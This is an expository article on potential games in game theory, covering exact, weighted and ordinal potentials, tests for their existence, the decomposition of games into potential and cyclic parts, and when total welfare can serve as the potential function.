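# Potential games with total welfare as the potential function

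## Games, payoffs, total welfare and potential functions

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Describing everyone's incentives normally takes a separate payoff function for each participant. In a potential game a single function is enough, because whenever one participant changes strategy and the others don't, the function changes by exactly as much as that participant's payoff. *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) lists applications including genetic competition, traffic networks, competition between firms, and the pricing of externalities (costs or benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker).

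Sometimes the potential function is total welfare, the sum of everyone's benefits minus the real costs. Any change of strategy by one player then changes that player's payoff by exactly as much as it changes total welfare. This is a demanding condition, and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known potential game, doesn't meet it, because a player who defects from mutual cooperation gains while total welfare falls.

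### Players, strategies and equilibrium

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) describes a game by a finite set of players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and one payoff function per player. A strategy profile $s = (s_i, s_{-i})$ contains one strategy for every player, where $s_i$ denotes player $i$'s strategy and $s_{-i}$ the other players' strategies. The payoff $u_i(s)$ is what player $i$ ends up with under $s$, counting any payments $i$ has made or received.

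A unilateral deviation is a change of strategy by one player while all the others keep theirs. A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by a unilateral deviation:

$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative strategy } t_i.$$

John Nash introduced this equilibrium concept in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) develops the theory more fully and assumes that each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. The equilibrium condition therefore covers only changes of strategy by one player at a time. Every player may dislike an equilibrium, as long as none can get a higher payoff by changing strategy alone.

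Players may also randomise among their strategies, which is called playing a mixed strategy. The same inequality then applies to expected payoffs. A profile in which no player randomises is called pure.

The inequality compares two payoffs of the same player, so it depends only on the difference between them. Adding 100 units to a player's payoff at every strategy profile therefore leaves the equilibria unchanged.

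### Transfers and total welfare

Suppose a baker spends 2 on making a loaf that a customer values at 5, and sells it for 3. The customer's payoff is 5 − 3 = 2 and the baker's is 3 − 2 = 1, for a total of 3. At a price of 4 the payoffs would be 1 and 2, which still add up to 3. The price is a transfer, which moves money from one person to another without creating or destroying value. Total welfare, written $W$, is the sum of the players' values minus their real costs, here 5 − 2 = 3, so transfers among the players don't change it.

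The players' payoffs add up to $W$ as long as all the money that players pay either reaches other players or covers a real outside cost. Economists call this condition budget balance. It would fail if the customer also paid a tax of 1 to a treasury that is not one of the players, because the two payoffs would then sum to only 2, while $W$ would still be 3.

Many theoretical papers skip this step and define welfare directly as the sum of payoffs. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) does so for games in which players can pay one another. The same paper points out that randomising never raises the maximum: expected welfare under mixed strategies is a weighted average of the welfare of pure profiles, so some pure profile always does at least as well. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) also starts from the sum of payoffs, and then defines the "residual welfare" left when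 one player's payoff drops out of the sum. A plainer name for that quantity is the others' total payoff. When payoffs sum to $W$, any unilateral deviation satisfies

change in $W$ = the deviator's gain + the change in the others' total payoff.

All of this presupposes that payoffs share a unit, since otherwise the sum means nothing. Money is the usual reading.

### From congestion games to exact potentials

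The theory of potential games grew out of congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal described in 1973. In these games, each player chooses a set of facilities, such as roads, and the payoff from each facility depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal used a single function for the whole game to show that every congestion game has a pure Nash equilibrium. The MIT lecture slides *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) define this function as a sum over facilities. Each facility contributes the payoff to a lone user, plus the payoff per user when there are two, and so on up to the actual number of users.

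Suppose two drivers each choose between a bridge and a ferry. The ferry costs each driver 4, however many use it. The bridge costs 1 for a driver who uses it alone and 3 for each driver if both use it. Rosenthal's function is minus the total the drivers would pay if they arrived one after another and each paid the cost at that moment. With both on the bridge, it equals −(1 + 3) = −4. If one driver switches to the ferry, it equals −(1 + 4) = −5. The function falls by 1, and so does the switching driver's payoff, from −3 to −4.

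By contrast, total payoff in the same example rises by 1, from −6 with both drivers on the bridge to −5 after the switch, because the driver who stays on the bridge saves 2.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley made a general theory out of Rosenthal's device in their paper *Potential Games*, which had a first version in 1988 and appeared in print in 1996. An exact potential is a function $P$ on strategy profiles such that, for every player $i$, every pair of strategies $s_i$ and $t_i$, and every choice $s_{-i}$ by the others,

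$$u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) = P(t_i, s_{-i}) - P(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

A game that has such a function is an exact potential game. Every finite game of this kind is equivalent to one of Rosenthal's congestion games.

The definition has a second form that is often easier to think with. If $u_i$ and $P$ always change by the same amount when player $i$ moves, then the difference $u_i - P$ does not change when $i$ moves, and so it can depend only on what the others do. As Sandholm writes it,

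$$u_i(s) = P(s) + d_i(s_{-i}),$$

where $d_i$ is some function of the other players' strategies. Every payoff in a potential game therefore has a part that all players have in common and a part that the player receives but cannot influence. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* characterises potential games by the same split, into a coordination game (everyone has the same payoff) and a dummy game (no one's own choice affects their own payoff).

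It follows that any profile that maximizes $P$ is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who could gain by deviating would raise $P$ above its maximum. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so $P$ has a maximum and the game has a pure equilibrium. $P$ also rises whenever a single player makes a profitable move, and results about how play reaches equilibrium start from this fact.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

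Monderer and Shapley illustrate their definition with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's payoff first, and the totals and the potential follow from the payoffs.

| Strategy profile | Payoffs | Total payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Row defects, column cooperates | 9, 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Row cooperates, column defects | 0, 9 | 9 | 3 |
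| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 12 | 0 |

We can check the last column by starting where both players defect. If the row player switches to cooperation, that player's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and the potential falls from 4 to 3. If the column player then cooperates too, that player's payoff falls from 9 to 6 and the potential falls from 3 to 0. Each time, the potential changes by the same amount as the payoff of the player who switched. The game is symmetric, so the numbers are the same if the column player switches first.

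The unique Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, where the potential is highest and total payoff is lowest. If one player switches to cooperation, that player loses 1 and the opponent's payoff rises from 1 to 9, so total payoff rises by 7. The potential falls by 1, the switching player's own loss, and does not include the opponent's gain of 8.

The split into common and uninfluenced parts locates those 8 units. Subtract the potential from a player's payoff and the remainder $d_i$ is −3 whenever the opponent defects (1 − 4, or 0 − 3) and 6 whenever the opponent cooperates (9 − 3, or 6 − 0). An opponent's cooperation is worth 9 to a player through this term. Since no player can affect their own $d_i$, it has no influence on anybody's choice. But it goes into the total. Adding the two payoffs gives

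$$W = 2P + d_1 + d_2,$$

which for mutual defection is 8 − 3 − 3 = 2, and for mutual cooperation 0 + 6 + 6 = 12. When one player moves from defection to cooperation against a defector, $2P$ falls by 2 and the opponent's $d$ rises by 9, and that makes the 7.

Apt's lecture slides *Potential Games* use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The potential equals the number of defections. Total payoff is 4 with no defections, 3 with one and 2 with two. The potential is therefore 4 minus total payoff, so whenever a player gains 1 by changing strategy, total payoff falls by 1.

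A forum post, *Moloch games*, offers an interpretation of results like this. It treats the potential as the goal that the group's dynamics serve, even against the interests of the members, and notes that this is very different from welfare. (Its own example has an arithmetic slip. With payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 and −1 otherwise, the potential of mutual cooperation is −2 if that of mutual defection is 0; the post prints −3. The ranking is the same either way.)

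Newer research also distinguishes total welfare from the potential function. *Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) studies players linked in a network, defines social welfare as the sum of all payoffs, and includes a theorem on the welfare suboptimality of the profile that maximises the potential.

### Weighted and ordinal potentials

The exact definition is the strictest in a family, and the looser members keep less of the information about payoffs.

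A weighted potential allows each player a positive scale factor $w_i$:

$$u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) = w_i \, [P(t_i, s_{-i}) - P(s_i, s_{-i})].$$

An exact potential is a weighted potential in which every $w_i$ equals 1. Doubling the column player's payoffs in Monderer and Shapley's Prisoner's Dilemma gives a game that has a weighted potential but no exact potential. The players can move one at a time from mutual defection to mutual cooperation in either order. If the row player switches first, the switching players' payoffs change by −1 and then −6, a sum of −7. If the column player switches first, the changes are −2 and −3, a sum of −5. An exact potential would have to change by both sums between the same two profiles, so none exists. The general test for potentials compares routes in this way. The original game's potential, with values 4, 3, 3 and 0, is still a weighted potential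 with weights 1 and 2.

A weighted potential preserves everything about a player's choices that doesn't depend on comparing that player's gains with someone else's. *Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2003) shows that a game has a weighted potential exactly when each payoff equals a constant times one common function, plus a term that depends only on opponents' strategies. Every player then ranks strategies as in a game where all the players receive that common function, whatever they believe the others will do, so the two games have the same pure and mixed equilibria.

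An ordinal potential keeps only the direction of each change:

$$u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) > 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad P(t_i, s_{-i}) - P(s_i, s_{-i}) > 0.$$

Yildiz gives a Prisoner's Dilemma that has an ordinal potential but no exact one. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, a lone defector gets 6 and the other player 0, and mutual defection gives the row player 1 and the column player 2. Defecting always raises a player's own payoff, so the number of defections is an ordinal potential. The column player gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator and 2 by defecting on a defector, while the row player gains 1 in both cases. The gains from mutual cooperation to mutual defection therefore total 3 if the row player moves first and 2 if the column player does, but an exact potential requires the two totals to be equal. Rescaling either player's payoffs cannot make them equal.

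His other example comes from economics. Firms choose quantities $q_1, \dots, q_n$ of the same good, each unit costs $c$ to make, and the price $\Pi(Q)$ depends on total output $Q$. Firm $i$'s profit is $q_i(\Pi(Q) - c)$. The function

$$P = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n \, (\Pi(Q) - c)$$

is firm $i$'s profit multiplied by the outputs of all the other firms. As long as those outputs are positive, a change by firm $i$ moves $P$ and the firm's profit in the same direction. With two firms and $\Pi(Q) - c = 12 - Q$, the maximum of $P$ is at 4 units each, which is the equilibrium, and the firms earn 16 apiece. Had they made 3 units each they would have earned 18 apiece. Even the sum of the players' profits, leaving consumers aside, has its maximum somewhere else.

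Replacing every player's payoffs with an ordinal potential keeps the same pure equilibria and the same profitable moves, but it can change which choice is best under uncertainty. Suppose two players each get 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. A function equal to 1 when they match and 0 when they don't is an ordinal potential. A player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to choose A or B expects 1.5 from A and 0.5 from B, so A is better. With the potential in place of the payoffs, both choices have an expected value of 0.5.

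Morris and Ui remark that work dealing only with equilibria needs only the best responses, whereas some models of noisy choice, in which a player makes an error less often when it would reduce their payoff more, also use payoff sizes. The claim that a player gains exactly what everyone together gains compares payoff sizes in a common unit, so it needs an exact potential.

### Only one potential to compare with welfare

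Any two exact potentials of a game differ only by a constant. So if one of them equals total welfare, every other one equals total welfare plus a constant.

Any two exact potentials $P$ and $P'$ of the same game differ only by a constant. When one player deviates, $P$ and $P'$ both change by that player's payoff change, so $P - P'$ stays the same. Any strategy profile can be reached from any other by switching the players' strategies one at a time, so $P - P'$ is the same at every profile.

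In the first Prisoner's Dilemma above, potential minus total welfare is 2 at mutual defection, −6 when one player defects and −12 at mutual cooperation. The difference isn't constant, so total welfare is not an exact potential of that game, and choosing a different potential for the comparison would not change this.

Ordinal potentials are not unique in this sense. In the same game, replacing the values 4, 3, 3, 0 with 4, 3, 2, 0 also gives an ordinal potential, because no unilateral deviation connects the two middle profiles, so their relative order doesn't matter.

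Total welfare $W$ can also be a weighted potential without being an exact one. If two partners share all benefits and costs equally, each gets $W/2$. Then $W/2$ is an exact potential, and $W$ is a weighted potential with weights of one half. The partners make the same choices as they would if each received all of $W$. But a partner who does something worth 10 to the pair gains only 5, and for $W$ to be an exact potential the partner would have to gain 10.

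The potential does not determine welfare. Candogan and colleagues compare two versions of a coordination game in which each of two players chooses O or F. In the first, the payoffs are 3 and 2 if both choose O, 2 and 3 if both choose F, and 0 otherwise. The second adds 1 to the row player's payoff whenever the column player chooses O. The row player cannot influence that choice, so the bonus does not change either player's incentives, and the two games have the same equilibria and the same potential. The potential is 3 at both pure equilibria, 1 when the row player chooses O and the column player chooses F, and 0 in the opposite case. Total payoff is 5 at both of these equilibria in the first game, but in the second it is 6 when both choose O and 5 when both choose F.

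They also prove that changes of this kind, which leave every incentive alone, can do much more than shift a total by 1. In any game with pure equilibria, one can adjust only the terms $d_i$, which player $i$ cannot influence, so that the pure equilibria become exactly the Pareto optimal profiles, those from which no one can gain without someone else losing. Efficiency in a potential game therefore depends on terms that have no effect on how anyone plays.

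A game's payoffs determine whether total welfare is an exact potential. When is this the case, and what does it imply about the outcomes that self-interested players reach?

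## Checking that a game has a potential, and computing it

If a game has no exact potential, total welfare cannot be one. Monderer and Shapley's *Potential Games* gives a test for whether a game has an exact potential that uses only the payoffs, so we can run it without first guessing the potential.

### Four deviations that end where they began

A closed path of deviations ends at the profile where it began. An exact potential returns to its starting value along such a path, so the deviators' payoff changes must sum to zero. Monderer and Shapley (Theorem 2.8) proved the converse, that a game has an exact potential if these changes sum to zero around every closed path.

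Even a small game has infinitely many closed paths, but by their Corollary 2.9 it is enough to check those with four steps. Player $i$ switches from $s_i$ to $t_i$, player $j$ switches from $s_j$ to $t_j$, then $i$ switches back and $j$ switches back. Everyone else stays put, so we can leave their strategies out of the notation:

$$[u_i(t_i,s_j)-u_i(s_i,s_j)]+[u_j(t_i,t_j)-u_j(t_i,s_j)]+[u_i(s_i,t_j)-u_i(t_i,t_j)]+[u_j(s_i,s_j)-u_j(s_i,t_j)]=0.$$

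Monderer and Shapley's Prisoner's Dilemma has only one such four-step path. Starting from mutual defection, the row player switches to cooperation and loses 1, then the column player does the same and loses 3. The row player returns to defection and gains 3, then the column player does too and gains 1. The sum is −1 − 3 + 3 + 1 = 0, so the game passes. Doubling the column player's payoffs makes the sum −1 − 6 + 3 + 2 = −2, so that version fails.

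Checking four-step paths is enough because, if every square sums to zero, so does every closed path. Suppose a move by $i$ comes directly before a move by $j$. The two orders of these moves are the two ways round a square, so swapping them doesn't change the sum. We can therefore rearrange any closed path, one swap at a time, until all of player 1's moves come first, then all of player 2's, and so on. Because the path is closed, player 1's moves end at the strategy player 1 started with. Nobody else moves in the meantime, so player 1's payoff changes cancel. The same holds for every other player, so the whole sum is zero.

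Liu and Zhu (2015), in *On Potential Equations of Finite Games*, write the condition in terms of the difference between the two players' payoffs, $r = u_j - u_i$:

$$r(s_i,s_j)-r(t_i,s_j)-r(s_i,t_j)+r(t_i,t_j)=0.$$

This is the same sum with its terms regrouped, which makes some cases obvious. For example, in a symmetric game with two players and two strategies, $r$ is zero when both players choose the same strategy and takes equal and opposite values at the other two profiles. Every such game therefore has an exact potential.

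### Counting the squares

With three players and two strategies each, there are three ways to choose the two players who move and two strategies the third player can keep, which makes six squares. The eight strategy profiles are the corners of a cube, and the squares are its faces.

In a three-player example from Candogan and colleagues, drivers A, B and C choose between two roads. A loses 2 for each other driver on the same road. B loses 1 when C is on the same road, and C gains 1 when B is. If A stays put and B and C start on the same road, B gains 1 by leaving, C gains 1 by following, B gains 1 by going back, and C gains 1 by following again. The gains around this cycle sum to 4 instead of 0, so the game has no exact potential.

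The squares involving A also fail. If all three start on one road and C stays there, A gains 4 by leaving, B gains 1 by following, A gains nothing by returning, and B loses 1 by returning. These changes again sum to 4 rather than 0, because sharing a road with B lowers A's payoff, while B's payoff doesn't depend on where A is.

If each driver instead loses 2 for every other driver on the same road, all six sums are zero.

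Only five of the six checks are needed. If we go round each face of the cube anticlockwise as seen from outside, two circuits run along every edge in opposite directions, so the six sums always add up to zero. If five of them are zero, so is the sixth. Liu and Zhu show that the smallest sufficient number of equations for any game with $n$ players and $k$ strategies each is $(n-1)k^n - nk^{n-1} + 1$.

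The reduction in checks is larger when players have many strategies. An earlier shortcut by Hino numbers each player's strategies and checks only squares in which both players switch between consecutive strategies. This works because the sum around a large rectangle equals the total of the sums around the small squares inside it.

| Game | All squares | Squares of consecutive strategies | Fewest equations |
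|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 2 strategies each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 players, 2 strategies each | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 players, 10 strategies each | 2,025 | 81 | 81 |
| 3 players, 10 strategies each | 60,750 | 2,430 | 1,701 |

Each square involves only two players, so a game has an exact potential precisely when every two-player game obtained by fixing the other players' strategies has one. Liu and Zhu prove this as a corollary.

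### Building the potential step by step

Once a game has passed, computing its potential is bookkeeping. Sandholm gives the recipe: fix any value at one profile $s^0$, walk to any other profile $s^k$ by unilateral deviations, and add up the deviators' payoff changes,

$$P(s^k)=P(s^0)+\sum_{m=1}^{k}\left[u_{i(m)}(s^m)-u_{i(m)}(s^{m-1})\right],$$

where $i(m)$ is the player who moves at step $m$. The route doesn't matter, because any two routes together form a closed path.

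In the version of the road game that passes the check, let the potential be 0 when all three drivers are on the first road. The first driver to leave raises their payoff from −4 to 0, so the potential rises to 4. The second driver to leave goes from sharing with one driver to sharing with another, so their payoff doesn't change and the potential stays at 4. The third driver loses 4 by joining the other two, which brings the potential back to 0. The potential is therefore 4 whenever one driver is alone and 0 when all three share a road.

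### Smooth payoffs

Quantities, prices and effort levels can vary continuously, and then there are infinitely many squares. Suppose each strategy is a number from an interval and the payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. Monderer and Shapley's Theorem 4.5 then gives this condition for every pair of players, at every profile:

$$\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}=\frac{\partial^2 u_j}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}.$$

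The left side is the effect of $j$'s action on $i$'s marginal payoff, and the right side is the effect of $i$'s action on $j$'s marginal payoff. These effects must be equal. This condition is equivalent to the square test, because the sum around a rectangle equals the integral of the right side minus the left side over that rectangle.

The potential comes from the same walk as before, with an integral in place of the sum. Let $x(\tau)$ be a smooth path that starts at a fixed profile when $\tau = 0$ and reaches $s$ when $\tau = 1$. Then

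$$P(s)=\sum_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial s_i}(x(\tau))\,x_i'(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

In practice it is easiest to move one player at a time.

Consider two players who choose numbers $y_1$ and $y_2$ and receive

$$u_1=y_1y_2-y_1^2,\qquad u_2=2y_1y_2-y_2^2.$$

The cross-derivative of the payoff is 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, so the game has no exact potential. We can confirm this by going around the unit square from (0, 0). Player 1 moves from 0 to 1 and loses 1, player 2 moves from 0 to 1 and gains 1, player 1 moves back with no change in payoff, and player 2 moves back and gains 1. These changes sum to 1, the difference between the cross-derivatives times the area of the square, but an exact potential would require them to sum to 0.

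The game does have a weighted potential. To look for one, divide each payoff by its player's weight and run the exact test again. Weights of 1 and 2 turn $u_2$ into $y_1y_2 - y_2^2/2$, and both cross-derivatives are now 1. Moving player 1 first, from (0, 0) to ($y_1$, 0), contributes

$$\int_0^{y_1}(-2x)\,dx=-y_1^2.$$

Moving player 2 next, with player 1 staying at $y_1$, contributes

$$\int_0^{y_2}(y_1-x)\,dx=y_1y_2-\tfrac12y_2^2.$$

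The weighted potential is therefore $P=y_1y_2-y_1^2-\tfrac12y_2^2$. To check it, subtract: $u_1-P=\tfrac12y_2^2$, which player 1 cannot influence, and $u_2-2P=2y_1^2$, which player 2 cannot influence.

Weights are easy to find for two players whose cross-derivatives are constants of the same sign. With three players, the weight ratios must also be consistent across pairs. Write $a_{ij}$ for the effect of $j$'s action on $i$'s marginal payoff, and suppose none of these effects is zero. Then $a_{12}/a_{21}$ fixes the ratio of the first two weights and $a_{23}/a_{32}$ fixes the ratio of the second to the third. Together they determine the ratio of the first to the third, which must match $a_{13}/a_{31}$, so weights exist only if $a_{12}a_{23}a_{31}=a_{21}a_{32}a_{13}$.

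Ordinal potentials, which preserve only the direction of each payoff change, have no equally simple test. In *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games*, Ewerhart (2017) quotes Monderer and Shapley as saying they knew of no useful derivative condition, then proves one that can rule out an ordinal potential but can't establish that one exists. If a game has an ordinal potential, then at any interior equilibrium where the cross-derivatives aren't zero, some positive weights must make them match, though the weights may differ between equilibria. (Ewerhart's weights multiply the payoffs, while those above divide them, so the example would have weights 1 and ½.) So a game has no ordinal potential if, at such an equilibrium, more effort by one player encourages the other, but more effort by the other discourages the first.

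Some payoffs are not smooth. In price competition, for instance, a firm can lose all its customers by charging slightly more than a rival. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games*, replace derivatives with averages. For each pair of players $i$ and $j$, they subtract from $u_i$ its average over $i$'s strategies and its average over $j$'s strategies, then add back its average over both. They do the same to $u_j$. The game has an exact potential if and only if the two results agree for every pair. Sandholm had already found this test for finite games.

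### Reading the potential off the payoffs

This calculation is often unnecessary. A game has an exact potential if and only if each player's payoff can be written as a function shared by all players plus a function of only the other players' actions. The shared function is the potential. Hwang and Rey-Bellet base a test on this split.

Own costs and benefits never get in the way. Suppose each payoff has the form $u_i=w(s)+h_i(s_i)$, where $w$ is common to all players and $h_i$ depends only on $i$'s own action. Then

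$$P=w(s)+\sum_j h_j(s_j)$$

is an exact potential, because $P-u_i$ contains only the other players' own terms. In the example above, after we halve $u_2$, the common part is $y_1y_2$ and the own terms are $-y_1^2$ and $-\tfrac12y_2^2$. Adding the three gives the potential without any integration. The same shortcut works for firms that compete in quantities when demand is linear, because each pair of firms has one interaction term and it appears identically in both profits.

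To check whether a game has a potential, we can drop every payoff term that depends on only one player's action and look at the remaining interactions.

### Splitting a game that fails

A game that fails the test still has a part that behaves like a potential game. Candogan and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each strategy profile and a line for each unilateral deviation, and label each line with the deviator's payoff change. They then find the function on the profiles whose differences along the lines best fit these labels by least squares. Those differences are the potential part of the game, and the remainders are what they call the harmonic part. At every profile, the harmonic part flowing in equals the harmonic part flowing out, so it consists entirely of cycles.

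Every game splits uniquely into a potential part, a cyclic part, and the terms in each player's payoff that the player's own strategy doesn't affect. A game with three players and two strategies each has 24 payoff numbers. The potential part accounts for 7 of these 24 dimensions, the cyclic part for 5, and the unaffected terms for 12. The shortest test for a potential has 5 equations because it checks that the cyclic part is zero.

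Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are purely cyclic games. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Candogan and colleagues show that purely cyclic games generically have no pure equilibrium, but that it is always an equilibrium for every player to randomise equally over all their strategies.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, extend this kind of splitting to continuous strategies. They also explain the square test by showing that a game is a potential game exactly when it is orthogonal to every normalised zero-sum game, meaning a zero-sum game in which each player's payoffs average to zero whatever the others do. With two players, one such game has matching pennies on the four corners of a square, with payoffs of 1 and −1, and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying its payoffs entry by entry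 by those of the game being tested, then adding the products, gives the sum around the square, up to its sign. If all such sums are zero, the game has no matching-pennies component and is therefore a potential game.

The split can also be used to measure how far a game is from having a potential. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses it to define a single number that is zero exactly when the game is purely cyclic. If every payoff in the nearest potential game is within $\varepsilon$ of the original payoff, then at any equilibrium of the potential game, no player of the original game can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating.

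### Why a price on one's own action leaves the cycle in place

*Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, such as cars at a junction without signals, who announce priority levels and then use a shared resource in order of level. In the smallest case, two cars each announce low or high. The car with the higher level goes first, and car 0 wins ties. The car that waits gets −1, and the other gets 0.

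Suppose both cars start low, so that car 1 waits. Car 1 gains 1 by going high. Car 0 now waits, and gains 1 by going high too. If car 1 then drops back to low, its payoff doesn't change, since it was already waiting. If car 0 also drops back, its payoff doesn't change, since it still wins the tie. The four payoff changes sum to 2 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential.

The potential part of the split gives each car an incentive of ½ to go high, whatever the other car does. The cyclic part is a further incentive of ½ on each of the four moves, all in the same direction round the square, so it accounts for half of the total squared size of the incentives. At a junction with eight cars and 16 conflicting pairs, it accounts for one fifth.

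Suppose a regulator charges $c$ for announcing high. The gains round the square become $1-c$, $1-c$, $c$ and $c$, which still sum to 2. A car pays the charge when it switches to high and saves it when it switches back, so a price that depends only on one's own action cancels out of every closed path. With smooth payoffs, it cancels because its cross-derivative is zero. Lin and colleagues prove that no pricing of own actions changes the size of the cyclic part in games where each payoff is a sum of own terms and interactions between pairs. A price can still make the potential part larger, so the game may look closer to a potential game in percentage terms even though the cyclic part is the same size.

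Pricing can also eliminate a game's pure equilibria. For any $c$ between 0 and 1, all four gains in the two-car game are positive, so at every profile some car wants to move. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, although it had two before the charge. Lin and colleagues show that the same happens on any network of conflicts when a fixed order breaks ties, however small the charge.

Changing the payoff for each place in the queue does not remove the cyclic part either. If all $N$ agents conflict with one another, a fixed order breaks ties, and there are at least three priority levels, the cyclic part always makes up at least $1/N$ of the total squared size. Payoffs that fall by the same amount from each place to the next reach this minimum.

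A payment can cancel the cycle if it depends on both players' actions. In the two-car game, the cyclic part is a game of matching pennies: car 0 gains ¼ and car 1 loses ¼ when their levels match, and the reverse happens when they differ. Suppose car 0 pays car 1 ¼ when the levels match, and car 1 pays car 0 ¼ when they differ. Going high is then worth ½ to either car, whatever the other does, and the sum around the square is ½ + ½ − ½ − ½ = 0. The payments are budget-balanced because one car receives what the other pays. Lin and colleagues prove that side payments of this kind work for all the pairwise games they consider, and that no transfers with smaller incentives, measured by total squared size, would work.

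The two-car game now has an exact potential, which is half the number of cars that announce high. Total welfare is −1 at every profile because one car always waits.

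## Checking that the potential is total welfare

Side payments gave the two-car game an exact potential, but that potential is not total welfare. If both cars start low and car 1 goes high, car 1 gains ½ and car 0 loses ½, so the potential rises by ½ while welfare stays the same. To check whether welfare is the potential, we have to look at how each deviation changes everyone else's payoffs, and this requires the payoffs to add up to $W$.

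### Adding up the accounts

Write each payoff as a value minus a payment, $u_i(s)=v_i(s)-p_i(s)$. Here $v_i$ is what the outcome is worth to player $i$ after any real costs that $i$ bears directly, and $p_i$ is negative if $i$ receives money. Let $C(s)$ be any outside bill that the payments have to cover, such as a builder's invoice. Total welfare is $W=\sum_i v_i-C$, so

$$\sum_i u_i = W + C - \sum_i p_i .$$

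The payoffs sum to $W$ at a profile exactly when the payments collected there equal $C$.

It is easy to leave someone out when adding up total welfare. Fabi, Nadkarni and colleagues (2025) design a local electricity market for households that both produce and use power in *Automated Market Making for Energy Sharing*. The households trade among themselves, sell any surplus to the main grid at a low price and buy any shortfall from it at a high one. Suppose the grid buys at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and sells at 21, and the internal price is 15. If some households offer 10 kilowatt-hours and the others want 6, the buyers pay 90 cents. The sellers receive those 90 cents plus 36 from the grid, so the accounts balance only if we include the grid. If the households offer 6 and want 10, the buyers pay 174 cents, of which 90 go to the sellers and 84 to the grid.

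How much of those 84 cents is a cost depends on whose welfare $W$ measures. If the power costs the grid only 12 cents per kilowatt-hour to supply, then 36 of the 84 cents are a transfer to the grid's owner. All 84 cents are a cost if $W$ covers only the households, but if $W$ covers everyone, it must include the owner's 36-cent gain, which leaves a net cost of 48 cents.

Balance also has to hold at every profile, including those that aren't equilibria, because a deviation from an equilibrium can lead to one of them. Suppose two partners each decide whether to work, at a cost of 3. Their output is 12 if both work, 8 if one does and 0 if neither does, so $W$ is 6, 5 or 0. A contract pays each partner 6 if output reaches 12, and nothing otherwise. When both work, their payoffs are 3 and 3, which sum to $W$. When one shirks, the payoffs are 0 and −3, but $W$ is 5, because neither partner receives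 the 8 units of output. Border's notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) give a general contract of this type, which makes working an equilibrium only by withholding output after a deviation.

### What a deviation does to everyone else

Write $O_i=\sum_{j\neq i}u_j$ for the others' total payoff when player $i$ deviates. Once payoffs sum to $W$ everywhere, the welfare identity given earlier reads

$$\Delta W=\Delta u_i+\Delta O_i .$$

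$W$ is an exact potential if and only if $\Delta W=\Delta u_i$ at every deviation. Since $\Delta W=\Delta u_i+\Delta O_i$, this is equivalent to $\Delta O_i=0$ at every deviation, so no player can change the others' total payoff by deviating. The others' individual payoffs may still change, as long as the gains and losses cancel.

There is no need to run the square test from the previous section before checking whether $W$ is an exact potential, because a game that passes this check has one. With three players and two strategies each, the check takes twelve comparisons, one for each edge of the cube of strategy profiles.

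Budget balance alone does not make total welfare a potential. Suppose the two partners drop the contract and split their output equally, so the budget balances at every profile. When both work, each gets 6 − 3 = 3. If one shirks, the shirker gets 4 and the other gets 4 − 3 = 1. The shirker gains 1 and the other partner loses 2, so $W$ falls by 1.

Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies this free-rider problem in general. Border's notes prove one of the paper's central results, for partners who choose their own effort and whose pay depends only on the team's output. If their shares always add up to output, the effort levels that maximise total welfare cannot be an equilibrium.

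At the efficient effort, each partner's extra output is worth exactly what the extra effort costs. Each partner must therefore keep the whole of the last unit produced, which is impossible because the shares of one unit add up to one. This argument uses the slope of the sharing rule, and Border points out that it fails if the rule has jumps, so he gives another. Suppose output falls slightly short of the efficient level. Nobody can tell who shirked, so every partner's pay has to fall by at least the effort cost that partner would have saved by shirking. Near the optimum, each of these savings is about as large as the lost output. With $n$ partners, total pay must therefore fall by at least about $n$ times the lost output, but under budget balance it falls by exactly the lost output.

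The theorem depends on pay being a function of output alone. If payments can depend on who did what, they can sometimes balance and still give the right incentives.

A deviation can also help the others, and then the deviator gains too little. Goel and Sornwanee (2022), in *Algorithms for Decentralized Finance*, analyse a network in which participants divide a trust budget among links to one another. With a transaction rate of 1, a link with total capacity $c$ gives each of its two ends a payoff of $1-1/(c+1)$. A participant who puts one spare unit into an empty link gains ½, and so does the participant at the other end, so $W$ rises by 1. The others' total always changes by as much as the deviator's payoff, and the potential is $W/2$. (They also remark that equilibria of potential games maximise the sum of payoffs whenever they exist. This is too strong, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows.)

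Fabi and colleagues get a potential that represents the households' joint gains from trade with the grid. They assume a large population in which each household takes prices as given. Assuming that no single player can change prices is a common way to keep the other players' total welfare fixed when one player changes strategy.

### No interaction among all players at once

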